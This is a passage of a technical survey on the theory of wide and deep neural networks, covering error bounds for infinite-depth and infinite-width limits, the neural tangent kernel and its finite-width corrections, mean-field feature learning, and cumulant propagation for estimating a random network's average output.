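Chaintron and colleagues fitted constants of 0.8 and 2.5 for the last two terms using small networks, and they combined the terms as the square root of a sum of squares. Using those constants here gives an error of about 0.06 in the final state, whose entries are of order 1. That would be a good approximation, but the fit comes from tanh networks trained for 15 steps on 10 random examples and may not carry over to a language model. If the true constant multiplying the sum of the three terms were 11, the bound would already exceed 1 and be almost useless, since the entries themselves are about that size.

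Language models also contain attention blocks, which move information between the words of a text. In Chizat's framework, the counterpart of $M$ for these blocks is the number of parallel units, called attention heads, in each block. With heads of dimension 128, as in the Llama 3.1 models, a network whose state has 4,096 entries would typically have 32 heads per block, which makes $\sqrt D/\sqrt{LM}$ about 1.4. This may overstate the problem, because one head has many more weights than one neuron, and the detailed theorem covers only perceptron blocks. Still, a network can satisfy the condition by a wide margin in one kind of block and fail it in another.

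The bound in the sequel multiplies the sampling term by $t^{(k+2)/2}$, where $t$ is a logarithm that depends on $L$, $M$, $k$ and the allowed failure probability. For the same network, with ten steps ($k = 10$) and a failure probability of 1 percent, $t$ is about 25 even if we set the unknown constant inside the logarithm to 1, so the extra factor is $25^6$, or about 250 million. A summary that ignores logarithms omits this factor, which makes the bound useless at this size.

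### How the constants grow with training time

The constants in all these proofs grow with the number of training steps. In Chizat's theorem for general smooth blocks, they depend on $k\eta$, the number of steps times the learning rate, and some of the estimates behind them grow like $e^{ck\eta}$ for an unknown $c$. Doubling the number of steps while halving the learning rate therefore leaves these constants unchanged, but they grow as $k\eta$ increases. Chaintron and colleagues say the constants in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* grow faster than exponentially in both the number of steps and the number of training examples, though they expect a more careful proof to improve the dependence on the number of examples considerably.

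If the bound grew exponentially, say by 1% per step, it would grow by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps and about 21,000 in 1,000 steps. Sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt L$ when $M$ and $D$ stay fixed, so the network would have to be about 440 million times deeper to cancel a factor of 21,000. Training for twice as many steps would require roughly squaring the depth. Goodman warned about this kind of non-uniform approximation.

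The actual error may grow much more slowly. These proofs assume that every step can amplify existing errors, and they don't use the fact that training often settles down as the loss approaches zero. The 100-step experiment ended with the loss near zero and constants well below 1. But it used 10 training examples, and large models train on vastly more data for many thousands of steps. Neither the theorems nor these experiments show that the error stays small until the end of training for large models.

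### Random updates and commuting limits

With updates of order $1/\sqrt L$, noise remains in the limit and training is harder to analyse. One difficulty is that the forward pass multiplies the signal by $W_\ell$, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix. Theorists often assume instead that the backward pass uses an independent copy of $W_\ell$, which is another presumption of independence.

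Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, calculated the error from assuming independence in residual networks with one weight matrix per block. Before training, the mean squared error per entry is of order $1/n$ for width $n$, at any depth. After training, part of the correlation remains even at infinite width, so large width no longer justifies the assumption. However, each layer of a network of depth $L$ contributes only about $1/L^2$, compared with $1/L$ for the main effect of training. The total therefore still vanishes as the network gets deeper, with $1/L$ replacing $1/n$ as the small parameter.

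Under some nondegeneracy assumptions, Yao and colleagues prove that the training dynamics approach a limit with independent backward weights, and that the discretisation error is of order $1/L$. They also trained networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10, using either the real backward weights or independent ones. The two training curves nearly coincided at moderate depth with the $1/\sqrt L$ scaling, but stayed apart in residual networks without it.

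The width and depth limits commute if their order makes no difference, which is not the case in plain networks. Earlier work by Hayou and Yang proved that they commute for untrained residual networks with the $1/\sqrt L$ scaling. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, extend this to any fixed number of training steps when there is no activation function and training uses clipping. They bound the root-mean-square error in the output by

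$$C_T\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\Big),$$

where $C_T$ depends on the number of steps $T$ but not on the network's shape. Because the bound has no $L/n$ term, a network 20 times as deep as it is wide has the same limit as one 20 times as wide as it is deep.

The width part of the bound is sharp, since an untrained network already has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The depth part is probably loose. In experiments with up to 12,288 layers, Zhang and Hayou measured an error that fell roughly as $1/L$ after the first few training steps, and they don't claim their proved rate is the best possible.

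One gradient step shows where a rate of $1/L$ could come from. Let $y$ be the target output, $\eta$ the learning rate and $q_0$ the mean squared size of the input's entries. In the limit, the output after one unclipped step is $\eta\,y\,q_0\,e$. At infinite width and finite depth, adding up the contributions of the layers gives

$$\eta\,y\,q_0\Big(1+\frac1L\Big)^{L-1},$$

which is lower by a fraction of about $3/(2L)$, or 1.5 percent at 100 layers. The slower proved rate comes from comparing the random states of the finite and infinitely deep networks layer by layer, whereas this output depends only on averages of those states.

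The proof covers only linear networks. Zhang and Hayou also tested five nonlinear activation functions, including ReLU and tanh. Networks of different proportions again approached a common output as they grew. In those tests, the smaller of the width and depth went up to 256.

Clipping matters for how we measure the error. Without it, a typical network's output after one gradient step still approaches the limit, but at any fixed width the mean squared output goes to infinity as the depth grows. This happens because of very rare networks in which one particular weight is unusually large in every layer and the other weights are positive. In these networks, the signal grows exponentially with depth, and so does the gradient step in each layer. Multiplying $L$ such layers together produces an output that is exponential in $L^2$.

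In Zhang and Hayou's proof, these networks occur with probability about $e^{-L^2/(8n)}$, ignoring less important factors, but their squared output is about $e^{L^2/n}$, which more than compensates. As in very deep plain networks, a sample would almost certainly miss the rare networks that dominate the average.

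## The lazy kernel limit and whether feature learning lies beyond it

For networks without skip connections, the best-understood theory of training takes the width $n$ to infinity so that each weight barely moves. The network then behaves like a linear model, and there are explicit bounds on the error of treating it as one. But this limit excludes feature learning, because the change that training makes to the hidden representations vanishes as the width grows. Researchers disagree about whether corrections in $1/n$ can restore feature learning.

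### The neural tangent kernel

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose we use it to minimise half the sum of squared errors over training inputs $x_\alpha$ with targets $y_\alpha$. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ changes as

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_\alpha \Theta(x,x_\alpha)\big(f(x_\alpha)-y_\alpha\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_\mu},$$

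where $\mu$ runs over all the weights $\theta_\mu$. The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$.

This equation is exact at any width, but we can't solve it on its own because $\Theta$ depends on the weights, which change during training. Jacot and colleagues showed that at infinite width, under the standard scaling, $\Theta$ is the same for almost every random network and stays constant during training, which makes the equation linear. Errors on the training set then decay exponentially, and the trained network's prediction at a new input is a linear combination of the training targets, plus a term from the initial output. The coefficients depend only on the inputs and the architecture, so the targets can't affect which inputs the network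 treats as similar.

A small example shows why the kernel freezes and how much it moves at finite width. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, a single input equal to 1, and a single target $y$:

$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_iw_i .$$

Gradient flow on $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ moves the weights as

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=\frac{(y-f)\,w_i}{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac{dw_i}{dt}=\frac{(y-f)\,a_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

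The kernel is $\Theta=\frac1n\sum_i(a_i^2+w_i^2)$, which is close to 2 for standard normal weights. Differentiating $f$ and $\Theta$ gives

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\Theta\,(y-f),\qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt}=\frac4n\,f\,(y-f).$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves $\Theta\,d\Theta=\frac4n f\,df$, so $\Theta^2-4f^2/n$ stays constant throughout training. If the network starts at $f=0$ with a kernel of exactly 2, then the kernel when training ends at $f=y$ is

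$$\Theta_{\text{end}}=2\sqrt{1+\frac{y^2}{n}}.$$

At width 100 with a target of 1, the kernel grows from 2 to 2.01, while a typical weight changes by about 5 percent of its size. All $n$ small changes push the output in the same direction, so together they move it by 1. The kernel averages the squares of the weights, and the first-order effects of the changes on it cancel because $\sum_i a_iw_i=0$ at the start. This leaves only the squares of the changes, which are of order $y^2/n$.

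### Laziness as a matter of scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compare a model $h(w)$ with its linearisation around the initial weights $w_0$. Training either one from $w_0$ gives nearly the same path at first. They call training lazy if the two paths stay close until training stops. For squared error with target $y^*$, they show that this happens when

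$$\kappa=\|h(w_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}$$

is small, where $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Roughly, $\kappa$ compares how far the output has to move with how far it can move before the slope changes.

In the linear example, the slope has length $\sqrt2$ and the second derivative has norm $1/\sqrt n$, so $\kappa=|y|/(2\sqrt n)$ and the final kernel is $2\sqrt{1+4\kappa^2}$. A width of 10,000 gives $\kappa=0.005$ for a target of 1, but $\kappa=1$ for a target of 200. Chizat and colleagues therefore argue that laziness comes less from the number of weights than from a choice of scale, which is often implicit. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the model by a factor $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$, so even a small model becomes lazy when $\alpha$ is large.

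They also bound the difference between the outputs of the model and its linearisation. After a fixed training time, the difference is of order $1/\alpha$, with a constant that can grow exponentially with that time. For squared error, they give an explicit bound that grows only as the square of the number of steps. If the loss is strongly convex and the model has enough weights to fit any nearby target, the difference stays of order $1/\alpha$ for all time, with a constant that does not grow as training continues.

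The explicit bound is informative but loose. For the linear example at width 10,000 with a target of 1, it limits the difference after five steps' worth of training to about 12 percent of the initial error, while the actual difference is about a millionth.

It is less clear that practical networks are lazy. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, performed worse when trained in the lazy regime, sometimes no better than classical linear methods. They think laziness is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) agrees that training outside the lazy regime can do better, but also cites experiments in which the linear theory describes real networks well.

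### The first corrections in $1/n$

At finite width the kernel changes during training, and its rate of change depends on a new kernel with three inputs. That kernel's rate of change depends on one with four inputs, and so on, so the equations never close, like those for gases and turbulence. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) calls this sequence of equations the neural tangent hierarchy.

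Here, though, there is a proof that the higher kernels are small. Huang and Yau show that, with high probability over the initial weights, the kernel with $r$ inputs is at most of order $1/n^{r/2-1}$, ignoring logarithms. They close the hierarchy by holding the kernel with $p$ inputs at its initial value. For a fixed training set, the resulting error in the outputs is at most of order

$$\frac{(1+t)\,t^{p-1}}{n^{p/2}}$$

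after training for a time $t$. The effective small parameter is thus $t/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$, and the theorem applies only up to a time somewhat shorter than $\sqrt n$.

The theorem covers fully connected networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and its constants are unknown. It guarantees that the approximation lasts until training ends only for very wide networks. For the frozen kernel ($p=2$) and $N$ training examples, Huang and Yau need a width much larger than $N^{7/2}$, even if we ignore logarithms and assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. With 1,000 examples, $N^{7/2}$ is about 30 billion neurons per layer.

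Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, found a rule for counting powers of $n$. It applies to averages over weights of products of $m$ factors, each of which is the output or one of its derivatives. Each factor is a node in a graph, and two nodes are connected if both factors are differentiated with respect to the same weight and the product is summed over that weight. If the graph has $n_e$ connected groups of even size and $n_o$ of odd size, the rule bounds the average by order $n^{\,n_e+n_o/2-m/2}$. The rate of change of the neural tangent kernel has four factors, three connected and one alone, so $n_e=0$, $n_o=2$ and the exponent is $0+1-2=-1$.

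This rule is a conjecture, but Dyer and Gur-Ari prove it for linear networks, networks with one smooth hidden layer, and ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. They also simulated networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. For a quantity like the kernel's rate of change, they measured exponents of −0.98 for linear networks, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh, against a predicted −1. *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations* (2020) later addresses the conjecture for polynomial activation functions. To get from rates at the start of training to the total change later, Dyer and Gur-Ari also assume they can exchange the large-width limit with a Taylor expansion in time.

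Their method gives a formula for the first correction to the kernel. In the linear example, the third kernel is $4f/n$, which starts at zero, and the fourth is $4\Theta/n$, which starts at $8/n$. Inserting these into the formula gives a correction of $y^2/n$. This agrees with the exact answer, whose expansion is

$$2\sqrt{1+u}=2+u-\frac{u^2}{4}+\frac{u^3}{8}-\frac{5u^4}{64}+\cdots,\qquad u=\frac{y^2}{n}.$$

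The square root has a singularity at $u=-1$, so the series converges only up to $u=1$, or $y^2=n$. The table compares the exact final kernel at width 100 with three approximations. The last column uses the truncated hierarchy of Huang and Yau with $p=4$, which keeps the fourth kernel fixed at $8/n$.

| Target $y$ | $y^2/n$ | Exact | First correction | First four corrections | Truncated hierarchy |
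|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 2.010 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.47 | 6.00 | −10.0 | 4.16 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.1 | 102 | −7.7 million | 13.6 |

For a target of 20, the series with four corrections gives a negative kernel, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The truncated hierarchy is only 7 percent off, although it starts from the same third and fourth kernels as the first correction. The first correction computes the errors during training with the frozen kernel, but the truncated hierarchy uses the changing kernel, so its output reaches the target sooner and its kernel has less time to grow. The failure of the series therefore doesn't imply that every method based on the first few kernels fails. But the truncated hierarchy has no guaranteed accuracy for targets this large, and for a target of 100 its answer is a third too low.

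### Is feature learning a small correction?

Roberts and Yaida hold that feature learning appears at first order in $1/n$ and that we can calculate it there. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) takes the same view and extends their work.

Their diagrams replace long algebraic derivations with drawing rules, which also cover the higher kernels needed for training. They wrote what they believe is the first program to compute the first-order corrections for several inputs at once. In tests on networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the predictions matched averages over sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. They also prove that for ReLU the average of $\Theta(x,x)$ over weights has no finite-width correction.

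These comparisons are impressive, since 20 neurons is very narrow, but they concern networks at initialisation, so they don't test whether the first correction accurately describes feature learning. They also concern averages over weights, which can hide large differences between networks. In the linear example, the initial kernel averages exactly 2 at every width, but at width 100 its standard deviation across networks is 0.2, which is 20 times the change that training produces with a target of 1. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) avoids this problem by starting the calculation from the kernels of the particular finite network, so the $1/n$ correction only has to account for training.

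The opposing view is that learning in practice changes the hidden layers by an amount of order one, which a short expansion around the frozen kernel will miss. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, accept that first-order corrections are accurate when feature learning is weak, but say they can give wrong predictions when it is strong.

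The linear example can't show why this matters for what a network learns, because the trained function is the same whether or not the kernel moves. Only the speed of training differs. Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, gives an example where the result differs too. The inputs have $d$ entries, and the target depends on only one direction $w_*$:

$$y(x)=w_*\!\cdot x+\epsilon\,(w_*\!\cdot x)^3 .$$

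A fixed kernel with no preferred direction learns the linear and cubic parts separately. The cubic part could be any of about $d^3$ independent functions, so the kernel needs about $d^3$ examples to identify it, or 125,000 when $d=50$. A network that learns features can use the linear part to find $w_*$ and align its neurons with $w_*$. The network then has to learn a cubic function of effectively one variable, which takes far fewer examples. Ringel supports the claim about the kernel with a counting argument and presents the claim about the network as intuition.

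This is a strong argument against the frozen kernel, but it isn't decisive against perturbation theory, since a corrected kernel can also begin to favour $w_*$. Whether a few corrections are enough depends on how far the kernel has to move. If the network has to put nearly all its weight on one direction out of 50, the change is not small relative to the original kernel, and nobody has shown that one or two corrections can capture it.

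### Starting from a limit in which features move

The alternative is to change what we hold fixed as the width grows. Divide the output by $\gamma_0 n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, and multiply the learning rate by $\gamma_0^2n$ so that the output still changes at a normal speed:

$$f=\frac{1}{\gamma_0n}\sum_{i=1}^na_iw_i .$$

The kernel, with the learning rate included, is still $\frac1n\sum_i(a_i^2+w_i^2)$. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

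$$\Theta_{\text{end}}=2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2y^2}.$$

The width no longer appears, so with $\gamma_0=1$ and a target of 1, the kernel rises from 2 to 2.83 in a network of any width. Feature learning therefore persists in the infinite-width limit. Setting $\gamma_0=1/\sqrt n$ recovers the standard scaling.

Scalings that keep $\gamma_0$ fixed are called mean-field scalings. For deeper networks, *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) introduced the maximal-update scaling, which lets every layer learn as much as possible without making training unstable. Yang and Hu considered a family of scalings in which the size of the initial weights, the multipliers in front of them and the learning rates are all powers of the width. Every scaling in the family whose limit is stable and nontrivial gives either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both, and the usual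 scalings give a fixed kernel. In their experiments on word representations and on learning new characters from a few examples, the infinite-width limit of the maximal-update scaling outperformed both fixed kernels and finite networks.

*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends this classification to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. With these optimisers, the counterpart of the fixed-kernel regime is nonlinear, but pretraining is still useless in it.

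But the classification concerns infinite families of networks, and a single network belongs to many of them. A network of width 256 with the standard scaling is also a mean-field network with $\gamma_0=1/16$, and both formulas give it the same final kernel. Someone who widens it can hold $\gamma_0$ fixed or let it shrink, so choosing a limit means choosing the point around which to expand. In the linear example, a good choice depends on whether $\gamma_0|y|$ is small for the given network. Bordelon and Pehlevan report that when they held the feature-learning strength fixed, the loss and kernels of convolutional networks trained on small photographs evolved similarly across widths, which suggests that the mean-field limit is a natural starting point for such networks.

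Their dynamical mean-field theory describes this limit for deep nonlinear networks. As the width goes to infinity, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one random process. A neuron's signal is a Gaussian part plus $\gamma_0$ times the accumulated effect of training. That effect depends on kernels that compare the layer's activity on different inputs and at different times, and the kernels are averages over the neurons. To solve the equations, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, sample many neurons from the resulting process, recompute the kernels from the sample, and repeat until the kernels stop changing. In their experiments, the theory remained accurate in regimes where the frozen kernel and first-order perturbation theory both failed.

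Solving the equations takes a lot of computation and memory. Each kernel has an entry for every pair of training inputs and every pair of times, so 1,000 inputs and 1,000 time steps require a trillion entries per kernel. Linear networks are easier because their equations become algebraic and need no sampling. The theory also assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed as the width grows.

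The mean-field limit also has corrections in $1/n$. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field*, calculate how much kernels and outputs vary between random networks of finite width, without assuming that feature learning is weak. They find that feature learning reduces the variation in the final kernel in networks with one hidden layer. The same happens in the linear example, where $\Theta^2-4\gamma_0^2f^2$ stays constant, so a small deviation in the initial kernel is multiplied by $\Theta_{\text{start}}/\Theta_{\text{end}}$ by the end of training. At width 100 with $\gamma_0y=1$, the kernel's standard deviation falls from 10 percent of its initial value to 5 percent of its final value.

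In deeper networks, variation can grow much larger from layer to layer when feature learning is strong. The first correction describes simple tasks well, but Bordelon and Pehlevan say that higher orders seem to matter for large training sets and more realistic tasks. When they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, finite width changed the speed of training considerably, even after they averaged the outputs of many networks. A limit with feature learning therefore accounts for the order-one change in the kernel, but a practical network may still be too narrow for one correction in $1/n$ to be enough.

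The general theory also does not bound the total error. Such bounds exist for some special cases, including very deep residual networks, for which Chizat proved one. According to Chizat, the earlier treatments of infinitely wide and deep residual networks, based on dynamical mean-field theory and on the methods of Yang and Hu, are heuristic and give no rates.

### Bayesian theories and their approximations

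Another approach avoids following training through time. If gradient descent includes random noise and a penalty on large weights, and runs for long enough, the probability distribution of the weights stops changing. That distribution is proportional to a Gaussian prior times a factor that decreases with training error, so the trained network is a sample from a Bayesian posterior. Ringel defends this as a first step because the time-dependent problem is extremely hard, and because some researchers have argued that ordinary training is roughly Bayesian.

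At infinite width under the standard scaling, the posterior is again a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. Ringel notes that this limit requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, which he calls very unrealistic. To go beyond it, he and others use an approximation called kernel adaptation. In a network with one hidden layer, the difficult term is a product of two fluctuating quantities, one from the errors on the data and the other from the hidden neurons. Kernel adaptation replaces each in turn by its average while letting the other vary. The errors then reshape the distribution of the neurons' input weights, the neurons define a new kernel, and that kernel determines the errors. Solving these equations together gives a kernel adapted to the task, which can differ greatly from the fixed one.

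A further simplification is to treat the input weights of each neuron as Gaussian with an adapted covariance. For a target that depends on a single direction $w_*$, symmetry reduces the covariance to two unknown numbers, the variance along $w_*$ and the variance in every other direction. This is a form of Gaussian closure, and it works only while a single Gaussian describes the neurons' weights. Ringel shows that a small change in the target can bring a network close to a phase transition. Beyond the transition, some neurons specialise in $w_*$ while others don't, so the theory must use a mixture of Gaussians. The transition can be abrupt, and he links it to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

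Ringel describes this style of work as physics, which relies on approximations and typical cases and does not focus especially on exact limits. Kernel adaptation can describe changes that a short expansion around the frozen kernel would miss, but he gives no bound on its error, so it is uncontrolled by the definition used here unless someone supplies one.

He also doubts that any theory of this kind could be both complete and easy to solve. If simple equations gave the outputs of a network trained on a particular dataset, people could solve them instead of training the network, which he considers highly unlikely. He hopes instead that some properties of networks depend on only a few features of the data and architecture. His objection applies to predicting the result of training from the data. Someone who already has a trained network's weights faces a different problem, because they only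 need to estimate its behaviour on new inputs.

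## Computing the average output of a given random network

Given a network's weights, one can estimate its average output over random inputs without sampling by applying Gaussian closure layer by layer, but closure alone has no small parameter. Wu and colleagues showed how to turn it into a controlled approximation for wide random networks, with an error that shrinks at a known rate as the width $n$ grows. Their method, cumulant propagation, uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over standard normal inputs without running the network.

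The estimate is therefore a quenched average. Random weights enter only when the method is evaluated, since its squared error is averaged over many networks.

### From one layer to the next

Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. It starts from the cumulants of the input, which has mean zero, identity covariance, and all higher cumulants equal to zero. It then updates every cumulant up to some order $K$ at each layer and uses the first-order cumulants of the last layer as the estimate.

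The matrix multiplications need no approximation. If a layer's activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the signals entering the next layer have mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. Cumulants of order $r$ transform in the same way, with $r$ copies of $W$. There are $n^r$ such cumulants, so transforming them takes about $n^{r+1}$ operations.

The activation function is harder. Wu and colleagues expand it around a Gaussian with the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the neuron in question:

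$$\phi(z)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\hat\phi_k}{k!}\,\sigma^k\,\mathrm{He}_k\Big(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{He}_k$ are the Hermite polynomials, and $\hat\phi_k$ is the average of the $k$th derivative of $\phi$ under that Gaussian. For ReLU, $\hat\phi_0$ is the mean activation, $\hat\phi_1$ is the probability that the signal is positive, and $\hat\phi_2$ is the Gaussian's density at zero, where ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1.

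An ordinary power series around zero would not work. ReLU doesn't have one, and even for a smooth function, the variance of a signal stays the same size however wide the network is, so infinitely many terms would matter equally. The Hermite coefficients already include the effects of the mean and variance to all orders. Only the covariances between neurons and the higher cumulants are left, and these are small in a wide random network. For a single neuron, the mean activation is

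$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)]=\hat\phi_0+\frac{\hat\phi_3}{6}\,\kappa_3+\frac{\hat\phi_4}{24}\,\kappa_4+\cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ are the signal's third and fourth cumulants. Gaussian closure keeps only the first term. If a signal has mean 0, variance 1, no third cumulant and a fourth cumulant of 0.1, the fourth-order term lowers the mean ReLU activation from 0.399 to 0.397.

For two jointly Gaussian signals, the covariance of the activations is

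$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_k^{(i)}\,\hat\phi_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k .$$

### One ReLU layer at $K=1$ and $K=2$

In the first layer of a network of width 256, each signal has mean 0 and variance about 2, and the covariance between two signals is typically about $2/\sqrt{256}=0.125$.

With $K=1$, the method keeps the mean of every neuron and the average variance across neurons. After the ReLU, each mean is about 0.564 and the average variance is about $1-1/\pi$, or 0.682. To get the variance of the signal entering a second-layer neuron, the method multiplies this average by the sum of the squares of the neuron's incoming weights, which gives about 1.36, with some variation between neurons. Because the method ignores the covariances, this estimate is typically wrong by about $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.09.

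With $K=2$, the method also tracks the whole covariance matrix. It computes the new covariance of two neurons using only the first term of the sum above. Each signal is positive half the time, so a covariance of 0.125 becomes $0.125\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.0313$. The exact value is 0.0319. The neglected terms contain higher powers of the covariance, so their relative size falls as the network gets wider.

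For two hidden layers, we can calculate the error from ignoring covariances. To leading order in $1/n$, the mean squared error of the $K=1$ estimate is about $0.084/n$, or 0.0003 at width 256. Sampling would need about 3,100 runs to do as well, but the $K=1$ calculation takes about as much arithmetic as 1.4 runs.

### Why repeated indices need special treatment

A variance is the covariance of a neuron with itself, so the same series applies to the variances. But keeping any fixed number of terms leaves an error that is the same at every width, because the quantity raised to higher powers is now 2 instead of 0.125. In the example, the first term alone gives $2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.5$ instead of 0.682. Adding the second-order term raises the answer to 0.659, and adding the fourth-order term raises it to 0.672.

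The error then carries over into later estimates. With variances of 0.5, the estimated variance of the signals entering the second layer is 1 instead of 1.36, so a neuron whose signal has mean zero gets an estimated mean activation of 0.40 instead of 0.47.

For $K=2$, the solution is to calculate the variance as $\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)]^2$, which needs only two one-dimensional Gaussian averages. At higher orders, Wu and colleagues use what they call power cumulants. Whenever an index repeats, they treat $\phi^2$ or a higher power as a new function with its own Hermite expansion. Writing $X_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, for example,

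$$\kappa[X_i,X_i,X_j]=\kappa[X_i^2,X_j]-2\,\kappa[X_i]\,\kappa[X_i,X_j].$$

The indices inside each cumulant on the right are different, so truncating the expansion leaves an error that falls with width.

Odd values of $K$ need a second correction because of how random weights add up. The covariance of two different signals is a sum dominated by about $n$ terms, each containing a product of two independent weights. These terms have random signs and are about $1/n$ in size, so they add up to only about $\sqrt n/n=1/\sqrt n$. In a variance, the corresponding terms contain squared weights, so they are all positive and their sum is of order 1. Similarly, a fourth-order cumulant of four different signals is about $\sqrt n/n^2=n^{-3/2}$, but one whose indices come in pairs, such as $\kappa[Z_i,Z_i,Z_j,Z_j]$, is about $n/n^2=1/n$.

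With $K=3$, the aim is a squared error of order $1/n^3$. This allows neglecting fourth-order cumulants of size $n^{-3/2}$, but not those of size $1/n$. The random weights make the paired cumulants $\kappa[X_i,X_i,X_j,X_j]$ nearly equal, so a single extra number can represent them all. Wu and colleagues use the full trace, which is their sum over all $i$ and $j$. For $K=1$ the extra number is the total variance, so that version tracks an average variance as well as the means.

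To test whether these corrections matter, they removed both and repeated their measurements on networks with four hidden layers. The squared error stopped falling with width, as they had predicted from their analysis, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. Without the extra number, the $K=1$ version assumes that every signal has variance 1, so it estimates the mean activations in the first layer as 0.40 instead of 0.56, whatever the network's width.

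Mean propagation, as Christiano and colleagues described it in 2022, tracked only the means, like the version without corrections. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) write in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that ARC found the missing details only after it made beating sampling its goal. An approximate method for one network can look reasonable at every step and still have an error that more width won't reduce.

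### What the theorems guarantee

With these corrections, the first cumulants that the method omits have a squared size of order $1/n^K$, and Wu and colleagues prove that the final squared error is of the same order. The neglected terms are small because $1/n$ is small, and the maximum order $K$ sets the power of $1/n$ in the squared error.

The first theorem covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights of variance $2/n$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ that shrinks no faster than some power of $1/n$, there is a procedure that achieves a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. Sampling takes the same time, since it needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each. The second theorem reduces the time to $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, which is $n$ times faster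 than sampling.

The speedup comes from storing the cumulants differently. For $K\ge3$, the table of $K$th-order cumulants has $n^K$ entries, but one can write it as a combination of smaller tables with about $n^{K-1}$ entries in total and keep it in that form through every layer. This factorized version gives the same estimates as the basic one. The amounts of computation needed for a squared error of order $1/n^K$ at fixed depth, with $K\geq3$, are as follows.

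| Method | Operations, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | $n^{K+2}$ |
| Basic cumulant propagation | $n^{K+1}$ |
| Factorized cumulant propagation | $n^K$ |

At these tolerances, the factorized version is $n^2$ times faster than sampling. The theorem guarantees only a factor of $n$ because $K$ must be a whole number. A slightly stricter tolerance raises $K$ by one, which multiplies the running time by $n$.

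Both theorems give a rate with unknown constants, so we can't tell from them how wide a network has to be for the method to have an advantage. Wu and colleagues give their most complete proof for a simpler algorithm that works directly with the coefficients of a polynomial activation function. For the Hermite version, which they used in the experiments, they sketch in detail how the proof changes, again for polynomial activations.

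### How it performs at ordinary widths

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, with $K$ from 1 to 4. The results are averages over five random seeds. The correct answers came from running each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

At large widths, the squared error fell as $1/n^K$ for each $K$, so the predicted rate appears to hold for ReLU as well. At width 256 and with equal amounts of arithmetic, the error of the factorized versions was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Results for tanh and GeLU were similar. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

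These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time on a graphics processor, the method still beat sampling for two hidden layers but generally compared less well, which Wu and colleagues attribute mostly to unoptimized code. The factorized version also saves less computation at width 256 than the theory might suggest. Based on the leading terms of the operation counts, for $K=3$ and four hidden layers it reduces the basic version's operations by a factor of about 5, not 256, because its operation count grows with the square of the depth.

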